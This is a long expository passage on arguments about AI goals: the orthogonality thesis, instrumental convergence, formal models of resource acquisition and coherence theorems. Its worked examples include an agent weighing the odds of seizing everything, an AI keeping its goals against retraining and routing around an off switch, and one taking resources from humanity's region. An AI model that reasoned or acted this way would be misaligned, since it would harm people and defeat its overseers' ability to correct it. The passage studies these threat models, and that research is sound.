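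A commenter on the draft suggested that Convergence might be true if an agent needs some philosophical ability to improve itself beyond a certain point, and if the same ability leads it to one particular goal. Armstrong answered that he meant to show this was "very unlikely", not impossible, and asked why philosophical ability should lead to a shared goal if mathematical ability would not. The commenter replied that, among the minds we know, those that can improve their decision methods by philosophical reasoning also tend to choose their goals that way. Armstrong objected that philosophy has made progress only on how to pursue a given goal, but he granted that the argument was some small evidence. He had good reason to ask for a positive case for Convergence, but the lack of one may not make the idea very unlikely, since nobody knows much about how philosophical ability works.

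In another comment on the draft, a reader predicted that AI researchers would accept that arbitrary goals are possible but reply that their own approach will probably lead to a benevolent AI. Armstrong promised to add a disclaimer. In the published paper, he writes that the first AIs will come from a specific team using specific methods and probably aiming at a narrow range of goals. For designers, he writes, the thesis is mainly a warning not to count on intelligence to supply good goals. He also says that his arguments make the thesis more likely to hold for AIs we could build, but don't prove it.

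### The forms of the thesis on Arbital

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, mostly Yudkowsky's work, defends both the weak and strong forms of the thesis. Under the strong form, which Jessica Taylor later attacked, an agent that wants paperclips need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to think clearly about itself.

Yudkowsky explains the strong form with an example in which aliens pay us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make lots of paperclips, and we would still remember to eat. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same two problems, estimating how many paperclips a plan would yield and finding a plan that yields many. According to the strong form, it could solve them at least as well as we could. The strong form would be false if, for instance, the agent could keep wanting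 paperclips only if it was too limited to notice how pointless they are.

The thesis doesn't imply that any agent could achieve an impossible goal, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. But Yudkowsky says it would count against the thesis if an agent had special trouble making sure that it kept pursuing paperclips, or building a successor that would. The strong form is therefore a factual claim that could turn out to be wrong.

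The revision history that Morpheus, Yudkowsky and Bensinger left on the Alignment Forum shows that the strong form of the orthogonality thesis was reworded in November 2023. Under the earlier wording, there was no extra difficulty in "creating" an agent to pursue a goal. Read literally, this would mean developers could give an AI one goal as easily as another, which would make alignment far easier than Yudkowsky believes it is. The current wording refers to the agent's "existence" instead.

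One argument on the page, from the size of mind design space, repeats Yudkowsky's essays of 2008. Another concerns reflective stability, an agent's tendency to keep its goals even when it can change itself. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he doesn't want people to be killed and expects that taking the pill would lead to killings. A paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse to become kind, because it would expect fewer paperclips to result.

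The argument is convincing about pills that an agent is free to refuse. It doesn't cover cases in which developers retrain an AI without asking it, or in which an agent changes by accident. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a later paper in *Philosophical Studies* by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, challenges even the basic case by arguing that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals.

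Yudkowsky's most direct evidence is that researchers can write down formulas for agents that optimize whatever goal one inserts, though these agents need vast computing power and have to be larger than their environments. The simplest ones can't modify themselves, so they don't rule out the possibility that self-reflection pushes every agent toward the same goal. By early 2017, researchers had described agents that could reflect on themselves and keep any goal, but their computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If that means 2<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup> steps for a statement of length *n*, a statement of length 10 would take 2<sup>1024</sup> steps, a number with more than 300 digits.

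Yudkowsky argues that a critic must now claim that people could make such a design practical for an agent that protects all sapient life, but not for one that makes paperclips. He sees no sign of this difference. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects machines to become kind automatically. But nobody had a practical version for either goal, so the designs were weak evidence about which goals efficient agents can have.

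### The 2 + 2 = 5 test

Yudkowsky also checks whether his arguments prove too much by asking whether they would equally show that capable minds can believe that 2 + 2 = 5.

The argument from mind design space fails this test. Among so many possible minds, some presumably believe that 2 + 2 = 5, but we would expect those minds to be weak, defective or hard to specify. A skeptic can say the same of minds that want paperclips. Yudkowsky concludes that the argument supports at best an "ultraweak" form of the thesis, apparently the claim that such minds exist somewhere, however badly they work. The argument that different machinery would produce different preferences fails for the same reason as the little gray man, since different machinery would also produce different arithmetic.

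The other arguments do better:

- A paperclip maximizer has as much use for accurate science as an agent that wants people to be happy, so its goal puts it at no disadvantage in doing research. Bad arithmetic would be a disadvantage in almost everything.
- An agent that believes the sky is green has reason to look at a sensor and change its mind if the reading says blue. No sensor reading would lead a paperclip maximizer to expect more paperclips from ceasing to want them, so the Gandhi argument applies to goals in a way it doesn't apply to beliefs.
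- The explicit designs leave a blank for the goal. No comparable design works well while leaving a blank for the sum of 2 and 2.

In a comment on the page, Geraschenko (2016) made a similar complaint using circular preferences, like those of the traveler in Omohundro's money pump. The size of mind design space seems to suggest that powerful agents could have such preferences, but defenders of orthogonality told him these don't count as goals. He suspected that a better understanding of intelligence would rule out more goals. He thought the thesis was probably false if "goals" means whatever our present understanding permits, and true by definition if it means whatever powerful agents can have. He compared the argument from the size of mind design space to claiming that some integer must have two different prime factorizations because there are so many integers.

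Yudkowsky agreed that the argument from mind design space would prove too much if it had to stand alone, and said its purpose was to weaken the assumption that AIs must want some particular thing. He thought the Gandhi argument and the explicit designs avoided the problem. Geraschenko replied that the Gandhi argument shows only that agents will try to keep their preferences, not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. He was right, since an agent with circular preferences might defend them too and remain weak because of them.

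### Christiano and the 99 percent

Arbital's readers could vote on how probable they thought the thesis was, and Yudkowsky was among those who had put it at 99 percent. In December 2015, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that "99% seems clearly crazy" if the thesis is about agents that use their resources as efficiently as any others, which he thought was the sensible reading (Christiano 2015). He argued that the thesis is easy to defend if "arbitrarily powerful" agents include a crude search with unlimited computing power, but that it then has little bearing on the future.

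Yudkowsky asked whether it would be enough for a paperclip maximizer to think 95 percent as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources, and to have about equal technology. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, on which the gap shrinks toward zero as agents become more sophisticated. Even if 50 percent efficiency were enough, Christiano would call the thesis only "very likely". He found it much easier to imagine the thesis failing for human values than for paperclips.

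When Yudkowsky asked what kind of failure he had in mind, Christiano gave three examples:

- Systems that simply want to spread may have a basic advantage. A powerful agent might contain many internal processes and have to work constantly to stop some of them from multiplying at the expense of its overall goal. An agent whose goal was only to expand could let them compete freely.
- The best algorithms may naturally optimize what comes in through their senses. Redirecting them toward something in the outside world might then take a constant share of an agent's resources.
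- A goal may have to shape behavior in detail. If an agent devotes only a tiny fraction of its memory and internal communication to its goal, the goal can guide only its large-scale behavior, so an agent with a complicated goal might have to do slightly more work than one with a simple goal.

All of these possibilities would favor machines with simple or self-serving goals over machines that care about people, so none would make AI safer. Christiano therefore wrote that most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news. The thesis is meant to show both that a careless team could build an AI with bad goals and that a careful team could build one with good goals. His examples would mainly undermine the second claim.

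He didn't think a small loss of efficiency would be disastrous, though. If two projects raced to take over the world, and the productivity of each varied at random by a factor of about two, a project with a 5 percent handicap would still win about 48 percent of the time. After allowing for his other views, he put the harm at tenths of a percent, and called it "regrettable but far from catastrophic". He cautioned that the handicap would matter more in a longer race, if luck evened out, or in one with more competitors.

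Yudkowsky had written that he didn't say 99 percent lightly, but in this exchange he mainly tried to establish what they disagreed about, and he never answered Christiano's examples. A 2017 note on the page recorded Christiano's view that only some goals, perhaps not including human-friendly ones, might be stable in powerful AIs. Christiano had the stronger argument about confidence. The only robust support he saw came from agents with unlimited computing power, and we can learn little about efficiency from such agents.

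### How many goals count as "most"?

Claims of instrumental convergence usually refer to "most" goals or "a wide range" of goals. Arbital's page on the subject proposes a more exact definition. It starts with every computer program between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple language and treats each one as a utility function. It then discards those that would take too long to compute or would make the search for good plans hopeless. For each remaining function, it considers the best plan an agent could find. A type of strategy is convergent if, given what we believe about the universe, at least 90 percent of these best plans seem to belong to that type.

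The threshold is openly arbitrary, and the definition relies on an intuitive judgment about the result, not an actual count. The choice of programs matters more. Each extra bit doubles the number of programs, so about half of those on the initial list are exactly 1,000 bits long, and nearly all of them would look like gibberish to us. Developers don't pick goals from a list like this, so a strategy that passed the 90 percent test might still be right for a much smaller share of the goals a real AI could have.

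The test for resources is simpler. An agent will want to use all the energy it can get if, for any plan, there is a slightly better plan that uses one more joule. This condition holds for making paperclips, making diamonds and building a happy civilization. It even holds for keeping a single button pressed for as long as possible, since another star's worth of energy could help protect the button and raise the chance of success from, say, 0.999 to 0.9999.

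A convergent strategy also has to beat the alternatives, as in the example of the cheap and expensive tickets to San Francisco. Arbital applies this rule to the suggestion that an AI would trade with people and respect their property. Trade might produce far more paperclips than doing nothing, but the unopposed paperclip maximizer could make 10<sup>55</sup> by converting all reachable matter, so it would choose trade only if trade produced at least that many.

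The conclusion depends on the lack of opposition. Suppose that legal trade would yield 10<sup>52</sup> paperclips and that a failed attempt to take everything would yield none. By Shulman's comparison, the machine should make the attempt if its chance of success is above 10<sup>52</sup>/10<sup>55</sup>, or one in a thousand. If trade would yield half of the 10<sup>55</sup>, the chance would have to be above one half.

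The result is very different for the AI with the button. Suppose it has a 0.999 chance of keeping the button pressed if it cooperates, a 0.9999 chance if it succeeds in seizing another star, and no chance if the seizure fails. It should try only if its chance of success is above 0.999/0.9999, or about 99.91 percent. Both machines would prefer more energy, but the first would risk almost everything to get it, while the second would accept almost no risk. The test with one more joule shows whether an agent prefers more energy but not how strongly, and the danger to people depends on both.

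Convergence also makes unwanted behavior harder to correct. If developers change an AI's utility function to reward it for having an off switch, it might keep the switch and build other agents without one. Its new best plan may be the closest alternative that the developers failed to rule out.

### A mathematical model of taking resources

In November 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced an attempt to express Omohundro's argument mathematically. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen wrote the paper with contributions from Nate Soares, the institute's executive director.

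Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide an imaginary universe into a finite number of regions. At each step, an agent acts in every region, and what it can do there depends on the resources it assigns to that region. Its actions may use up resources or produce new ones, and resources can include machines and techniques as well as matter and energy. The agent's utility is a sum over the regions,

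*U* = *U*<sub>1</sub>(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + *U*<sub>2</sub>(*s*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *U*<sub>*n*</sub>(*s*<sub>*n*</sub>),

where *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the final state of region *i*. The agent always finds and follows the best possible strategy.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in a region that never reduces the agent's resources and at some point produces new ones. They have in mind projects that recover the resources put into them, such as building solar panels. They then consider an agent that is indifferent to what happens in the region where humans live. They prove that if a cheap lunch there would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without outside resources, every optimal strategy takes some resources from the human region.

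The result still holds if the agent cares a little about the human region. Let *u* be the most utility it can get elsewhere without outside resources, *V* the utility it can get elsewhere with resources from the human region, and Δ the difference between the best and worst states of the human region by the agent's own standards. Every optimal strategy takes resources from the human region if

*V* > *u* + Δ.

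If *u* is 100 and Δ is 10, an agent that could reach 120 with the extra resources will certainly take some. If it could reach only 105, the theorem does not guarantee that it will take any.

The theorems establish less than the surrounding discussion suggests. They guarantee at least one action in the human region that produces new resources. Putting a single solar panel on a roof would be enough, and buying something useful from the people who live there could also count. To show an agent taking all of a region's resources, Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy example called the Bit Universe.

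Each region in this universe contains a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which gives it one unit of energy and leaves a useless X, or spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1 or back. It tries to maximize the number of 1s, and may give some regions more weight than others. Suppose the human region contains 0101, the only other region contains 0000, and the agent gives weight only to the second. Without touching the human region, it can score 2 by burning two bits in the second region and using the energy to turn the other two into 1s. If it burns all four human bits instead, it can turn all four bits in the second region into 1s and score 4.

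An agent that doesn't care about the humans' region uses it for energy, but the humans aren't safe if the agent does care, either. If it values a 1 there twice as much as a 1 elsewhere, it turns the region into 1111. The people who live there may have wanted 0101, but the agent values only the number of 1s.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer several critics. One had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. In the model, however plentiful resources are elsewhere, an agent leaves a region alone only if taking its resources would use up more than the agent gained. This seems unlikely for Earth, where each square meter of land receives about 10<sup>7</sup> joules of sunlight a day. Others had argued that trade and cooperation are convergent too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that an agent will trade, but only when it gains more from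 trade than from force. They think it is reasonable to expect trade as long as the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

These answers are sound given the model's assumptions, but the assumptions largely determine them. The model treats other agents only as part of the environment and lets the agent predict the results of its actions perfectly, so the agent never has to weigh the risk that people will resist successfully. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so nobody can switch it off unless the modeler adds a special rule, and the model handles self-preservation only crudely. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge these shortcomings and say the model can't show when an agent with realistic limits would start to behave this way. They also don't measure what share of goals would lead an agent to take resources. Alex Turner later tried to measure what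 share would lead an agent to seek power.

They suggest avoiding the danger either by building systems that don't maximize anything or by giving maximizers goals that include what people care about. The first is harder than it sounds, because an agent that accepts any plan above a certain level of expected utility might still choose to build a powerful maximizer as a reliable way to reach that level.

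A LessWrong post, *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, described the paper as a proof of instrumental convergence within a reasonable toy model. The paper left the post's author slightly more worried about AI. A commenter objected that the convergence hypothesis cannot be proved because it is not a mathematical statement. In the commenter's view, one can only build models in which something like it happens, and ask how much the result depends on the details and how realistic the model is. The post's author agreed and promised to change the wording. The commenter still expected convergence to appear in a wide range of such models, and thought this would tell us something about the real world.

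## 2017 to 2026: whether rationality makes an AI pursue goals

Benson-Tilsen and Soares define the agent in their model as one that maximizes a utility function, but a real AI might not maximize anything. People who expect a very capable AI to do so usually rely on the coherence argument, according to which an agent that does not maximize expected utility will accept avoidable losses, and capable agents will learn to avoid them. Omohundro had already relied on this argument in 2008. If it works, it supports the second step of the argument for catastrophe, that the AI is goal-directed, without any premise about how people train machines.

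### From avoiding waste to having a utility function

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), written for Arbital, is the best-known statement of the argument. It begins with a money pump like Omohundro's, in which someone with circular tastes in pizza accepts a series of swaps and ends up with the slice they started with and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy because keeping the original slice does strictly better.

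His next example has no swindler in it. A hospital administrator has $100 million and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. Suppose he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child, and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. Without the transplant he could have bought the machine, saved two more lives and had $900,000 left. To rule out every improvement of this kind, he has to buy whatever saves lives for less than some fixed price, say $500,000 each, and refuse whatever costs more. He then behaves as if a life had a price in dollars, even if he would be horrified to name one. (The rule bends a little when a project is too big for the money he has left.)

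Probabilities come in for the same reason. Someone who thinks a coin has a 60 percent chance of heads and a 70 percent chance of tails would value a promise of 0.8 apples on either result at

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples.

They would give up a whole apple for this promise and be certain to end up with 0.8.

The most interesting case is the Allais paradox, a famous psychology experiment that Yudkowsky adapts slightly. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. Each choice seems sensible, but no utility function fits both. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice requires

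U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m),

while the second requires

0.5 × U($1m) < 0.45 × U($5m).

Doubling both sides of the second line gives the opposite of the first.

To turn this into a loss, Yudkowsky imagines a switch that selects either a certain $1 million or a 90 percent chance of $5 million. It starts on the certain million. Someone will then toss a coin, and the player gets nothing if it lands heads. Before the toss, the options are therefore a 50 percent chance of $1 million and a 45 percent chance of $5 million, so the player pays a penny to switch to the second. If the coin lands tails, a certain million is available again, and the player pays another penny to switch back. The player has then spent two cents to leave the switch where it started. If the coin lands heads, the player has wasted one cent.

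Yudkowsky calls his examples intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist. For the theorem itself, he refers to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he says he doesn't know how to reduce to a simple demonstration. He also grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He therefore claims only that a powerful AI should look to us at least approximately like an expected utility maximizer, because any remaining waste would be too subtle for people to notice.

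### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Much of the later debate refers to a different result, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s and which Yudkowsky's essay never mentions. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. There are four axioms:

- Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
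- Transitivity means that an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, also likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence means that a preference for X over Y survives if chance first decides whether the agent gets its choice or some third thing. Most people in the Allais experiment violate this axiom.
- Continuity means that no outcome is infinitely good or bad. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will accept a small enough risk of Z for the sake of getting X instead of Y, and it will not give up Y for a small enough chance of X.

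An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. The theorem is about describing preferences compactly. With ten outcomes, there are infinitely many lotteries, but ten numbers are enough to predict every choice among them. The theorem does not concern money pumps or restrict which outcomes an agent may like.

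### The twitching robot

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued on the Alignment Forum that this last freedom makes the coherence argument much weaker than it seems. He asked readers to consider a robot that only twitches. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* an action, and define

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the robot would in fact do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The robot gets the highest possible score at every moment, so it is a perfect expected utility maximizer, and nobody can exploit it. Yet it doesn't look goal-directed in Shah's intuitive sense, and it has no use for energy or computers. For any behavior, we can construct a utility function in the same way that the behavior maximizes. We therefore can't predict anything about what an AI will do from knowing only that it maximizes some utility function.

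One reader, who had used the construction in an earlier paper, pointed out that it needs a small fix if the robot could stop existing. The score has to stay at zero forever after a wrong move. Otherwise the robot might score higher by breaking its pattern once, surviving, and collecting more points later.

The construction depends on attaching utility to whole histories of the world and not just to its state at one moment. Someone who flies to Paris and then flies home has paid twice to end up where they began. The airline has money-pumped them if only the final state counts, but not if the history counts and they wanted to visit Paris. Ngo raised a related doubt in 2019. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern an agent's preferences between hypothetical options at a single instant, but people who apply them to AI mean consistency in its behavior over time, which needs a new definition.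 A definition based on momentary states would classify much sensible behavior as inconsistent, while one based on histories would not rule out any behavior.

Shah did not conclude that AI will be harmless. He thought people might well build goal-directed agents, but he wanted the case for this to rest on facts about people and not on a theorem. He later added an argument that I find hard to resist—

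a thought experiment about a universe that an AI can predict perfectly. Probability has no role there, so the theorem shrinks to the claim that the AI's preferences are transitive. A hostile AI would be no less dangerous in such a universe, yet nobody would think that the danger follows from transitivity alone.

Shah also used the construction to argue that a small error in a utility function need not be disastrous. Suppose a function assigns 1 to every history its designers want and 0 to the rest, except that it mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which somebody stubs a toe. This function is slightly wrong but nearly harmless. The errors that worried Yudkowsky in *Value is Fragile* concern something broader, such as whether people's experiences should reflect reality.

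*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that every object maximizes some utility function, but argues that if modeling something as a maximizer is useful, its behavior will seem goal-directed. This seems right. A twitching robot's utility function is useless for prediction, since we would have to know every twitch before we could write the function down. But we have to study a given AI to find out whether modeling it as a maximizer is useful.

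Yudkowsky objected much later, in the comments on Shah's post, that Shah had missed how the argument works in practice. He argued that if developers grade an AI on later outcomes, training will penalize strategies that run in circles and remove any overwhelming preference for particular histories. Another commenter replied that this is a good argument with an extra premise. Coherence arguments describe what an agent will be like if it cares about outcomes. The extra premise is that developers train AIs on outcomes, as they do when they reward a model for reaching an answer that a program can check.

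The same commenter imagined a class of teenagers trading in a pretend stock market who don't care about the fake money but would love to see prices of 69 or 666. The market would be full of easy profits that nobody takes. Someone replied that these students would soon run out of money, and whoever traded consistently would then set the prices. That is true of a market, because traders who lose money lose influence. An AI that passes up resources will lose influence in the same way only if it has competitors, or owners who would replace it.

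### Grace's pull toward goals

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts Shah's logic but rejects a conclusion many readers drew from it, arguing that coherence can make some behavior more likely even if it rules none out.

Her main point is that an agent can look coherent without being coherent. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument. Similarly, an onlooker can invent a utility function that fits everything an agent does, even though the agent's actual preferences conflict and give it a reason to change.

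Grace's more realistic example is a software assistant that buys a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. Its user pays $1 a week more than the original price and still can't attend the classes. The assistant's goal may have been exactly this series of purchases. But if its goal is for its user to have a good membership and keep their money, it is failing by its own standards. It then has a reason to reform, its makers have a reason to fix it, and a less wasteful competitor has an advantage over it.

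She expects the repairs to be modest. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to start caring about one exact sequence of balls, or about riding a dolphin. The repair will also make it more effective, like a company that stops rotating through three chief executives with different plans. Repairs should therefore tend to make agents more goal-directed, in Shah's sense as well.

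Grace does not claim to know how strong this pull is. Humans still fail the Allais test after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pull is evidently not overwhelming, though software may be easier to reform than people. Not every odd preference creates a pull. For example, an agent that always pays more for red balls on Tuesdays is consistent, so only its owner has a reason to correct it.

In the comments on Grace's post, Shah replied that he had been arguing against a different argument. People used to tell him that a superintelligence would be rational, would therefore maximize expected utility, and would therefore be dangerous. He objected to the unstated assumption that an intelligent system would care about something. He thought it questionable at best whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything, and he could imagine a superintelligent expert system that did not.

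Grace then distinguished between having goals weakly and having them strongly. An agent has goals weakly if it is drawn toward some outcomes at least some of the time, and strongly if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence could push an agent from weak to strong. Shah agreed that this made sense, but neither knew how strong the push would be. Another commenter suggested that Shah change "imply" in his title to "entail", since many people take "imply" to mean "make likely", and the title now uses the suggested word. AI Impacts' summary of the debate, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, states that the arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart. Shah said the summary looked good to him.

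This removed most of the disagreement between Grace and Shah. Coherence can strengthen goals that an AI already has, but the claim that it has any goals needs a separate argument. It is a fairly modest assumption that a system trained to complete tasks has weak goals in Grace's sense.

Ngo was less satisfied. He thought nobody could yet say what it means for a real machine to maximize expected utility, because its preferences could be identified only through its behavior, and Shah's objection applies to any definition based on behavior. He compared utility to the health points of game characters, who die when their points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, replied that a points system that told doctors whom to treat first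 would be a great advance, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed about choosing patients, but said a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about livers. By his analogy, utility may summarize an AI's choices reasonably well but still be a poor guide to what happens inside it.

### Thornley's missing theorem

In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed a premise that both sides had mostly left alone. People who use the coherence argument often cite theorems as showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and concluded that none of them shows this.

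| Theorem or argument | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit a utility function | It does not concern losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that break the rules of probability lead an agent to accept bets that guarantee a loss | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It concerns neither losses nor preferences |
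| Complete class theorem | A strategy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some suitable set of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest, so a lot depends on whether capable agents must have complete preferences. Thornley argues that they need not. Suppose an agent prefers a Fabergé egg (A) to the same egg minus a dollar (A−), but has no preference between A and a long-lost wedding album (B). If it were exactly indifferent between A and B, it would prefer B to A−. But it may have no preference between B and A− either, in which case Thornley says it has a preferential gap between A and B. Forcing the agent to choose doesn't remove the gap, because it can choose arbitrarily.

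Such an agent looks easy to exploit:

1. It has A, and someone offers B in exchange. It has no preference, so it may accept.
2. The same person offers A− in exchange for B. Again it has no preference, so it may accept.

The agent now has the egg and is a dollar poorer. But its preferences didn't require it to make both trades. Thornley proposes that the agent follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having given up A, it will refuse A− and keep the album.

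Thornley shows that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent passed up A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy would cause trouble if it ruled out B as worse than A, leaving only C, which the agent likes less than B. But since the agent's strict preferences are transitive, C would also be worse than A. An agent that looked ahead would have seen that both were worse than A, and would have taken A.

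A simpler policy, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth had suggested earlier, is for the agent to trade only for something it strictly prefers. This also prevents the two trades above. But suppose the second offer were A+, the egg plus a dollar. The agent would refuse to trade A for B and so miss the chance to end up with A+.

Thornley's policy requires the agent to remember what it turned down. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has a stronger money pump against gaps, but it relies on the principle that only the options still available should affect a choice. A perfectly rational agent might obey that principle, but it is hard to see why an AI would have to, since remembering past offers is easy for a computer and protects it from loss.

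Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proof was easy to complete. He said that a money pump could exploit an agent with circular preferences. If an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to drain its money, and it could hardly object. Adding the complete class theorem, he wrote, would then give a coherence theorem. Thornley answered that an agent with his policy would object to the swap that mattered. Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that was incoherent but not dominated. Without one, he complained, one might as well point to a rock, which can't be exploited because it has no preferences. Thornley said that a rock was the wrong comparison because it can be treated as indifferent between everything, while his agent prefers A to A−.

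Others found better objections. One commenter considered an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. It starts with C, pays a dollar for B and another for A, then accepts a dollar to go back to C, so it ends up a dollar poorer. Thornley's policy doesn't prevent this, because C with a dollar is better than the C it gave up. Thornley agreed, but noted that the trick fails if the agent has a gap between A and C instead of being indifferent, and knows in advance what trades it will be offered. Another commenter thought that an agent with one gap was so close to an expected utility maximizer that the difference hardly mattered. Thornley replied that an agent can have many gaps and behave quite differently.

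Thornley was right that the theorems do not establish completeness, and Yudkowsky's repair works only against an agent that forgets what it has turned down. This matters less for AI risk than the dispute might suggest. An agent with gaps in its preferences can still plan, will still choose A over A−, and has a reason to acquire money or computing power if they would get it more of what it wants. But it doesn't follow that a powerful AI that doesn't maximize expected utility must eventually become one that does. This could be useful to designers, and Thornley later proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build AIs that don't resist being shut down.

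### A theorem about distant outcomes

Wentworth and David Lorell returned to Shah's objection in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). They describe a world in which the current state and the agent's action completely determine the next state. The agent can assign any values to the possible states at some final time, and it values earlier events only for the final state they lead to. They prove that some policies are not optimal for any set of values, except the trivial set in which all final states are equally good.

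Suppose a robot can move between a red, a blue and a green room at every step but always stays where it is. If this policy is optimal, red must be at least as good as blue, because a robot that starts in the red room could end up in the blue one but doesn't. By the same reasoning, blue must be at least as good as red, and green must be equal to both. The policy is therefore optimal only if it doesn't matter where the robot ends up, in which case every other policy is optimal too.

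A policy that sometimes ends in X when it could have reached Y, and sometimes ends in Y when it could have reached X, can be optimal only if X and Y have the same value. Similarly, if the policy is only approximately optimal, X and Y must have approximately the same value. If a chain of exact equalities connects all the final states, the policy can be optimal only for trivial values, which make every final state equally good. If no such chain connects them all, the policy is optimal for some nontrivial values.

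Wentworth and Lorell's proof doesn't involve a swindler, so it avoids the objection that nobody would bother to money-pump a real AI. It also shows how to block Shah's construction, which works only if utility can depend on what the agent does along the way. Wentworth and Lorell concede that if rewards at earlier steps are allowed, any policy is optimal for some set of rewards. They conclude that coherence has real content when an agent is trying to influence things far in the future.

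The theorem involves no uncertainty, and Wentworth and Lorell say the proof would fail if the agent didn't know what state it was in, though they expect the main lesson to carry over. More importantly, the theorem assumes an agent with values about the final state, the premise Shah wanted someone to defend. It also doesn't show that the robot that stays put has wasted anything. Suppose an agent with a gap between the egg and the album keeps whichever it has. Its choices don't fit any nontrivial values over final states, but it never gives up something for a thing it likes less. Wentworth and Lorell would answer that coherence concerns the preferences that choices reveal, whatever other preferences the agent may have. The agent is incoherent under that definition, but incoherence in this sense needn't make it worse off.

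### Do capable AIs become more consistent?

Researchers have also begun to measure consistency in AI systems. *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika and colleagues (2025), examined the choices that language models make between pairs of described outcomes. It found that larger models have more consistent preferences, which is roughly what one would expect from the coherence argument.

Another line of work points the other way. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed what he called the hot mess theory of intelligence, according to which more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, and a single goal describes them less well. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) tests a version of this idea on the errors of AI models, using the formula

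error = bias² + variance.

On a multiple-choice question, a model with high bias keeps picking the same wrong answer, while one with high variance picks different answers on different attempts. The paper defines error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. If bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, error-incoherence is 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3), or 75 percent. The main finding is that errors become less consistent as tasks get longer. In an artificial test environment, variance also came to make up most of the error as models grew.

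If a model's errors simply added up, error-incoherence would fall as tasks got longer, because steady errors accumulate while random ones partly cancel. Suppose that every step of a task adds a bias of 0.5 and independent random noise with a variance of 1. After one step, error-incoherence is 1/1.25, or 80 percent. After a hundred steps, the bias has grown to 50 and the variance to 100, so error-incoherence is 100/2,600, or about 4 percent. If error-incoherence instead rises with task length in real models, their mistakes probably don't just add up. An early slip may send the rest of an attempt in a new direction.

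The two lines of measurement are compatible. One tests which outcomes a model chooses when they are described to it, and the other tests how it fails at tasks, so a model could have stable preferences and still carry them out erratically. Error-incoherence is also the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. If bias² falls from 0.3 to 0.05 and variance from 0.3 to 0.15, error-incoherence rises from 50 to 75 percent, although total error falls by two thirds.

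*The Hot Mess of AI* compares failures that come mostly from variance to industrial accidents, and failures that come mostly from bias to the steady pursuit of a wrong objective. The argument for catastrophe depends on the second kind. If many failures are random, the second kind is a smaller part of what goes wrong today, but that doesn't show it is harmless, because an AI that fails erratically at most things could still pursue one bad aim consistently. A model's consistent answers about hypothetical outcomes are not evidence of such an aim unless the model also acts on them.

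## 2019 to 2025: attempts to prove that most goals favor power

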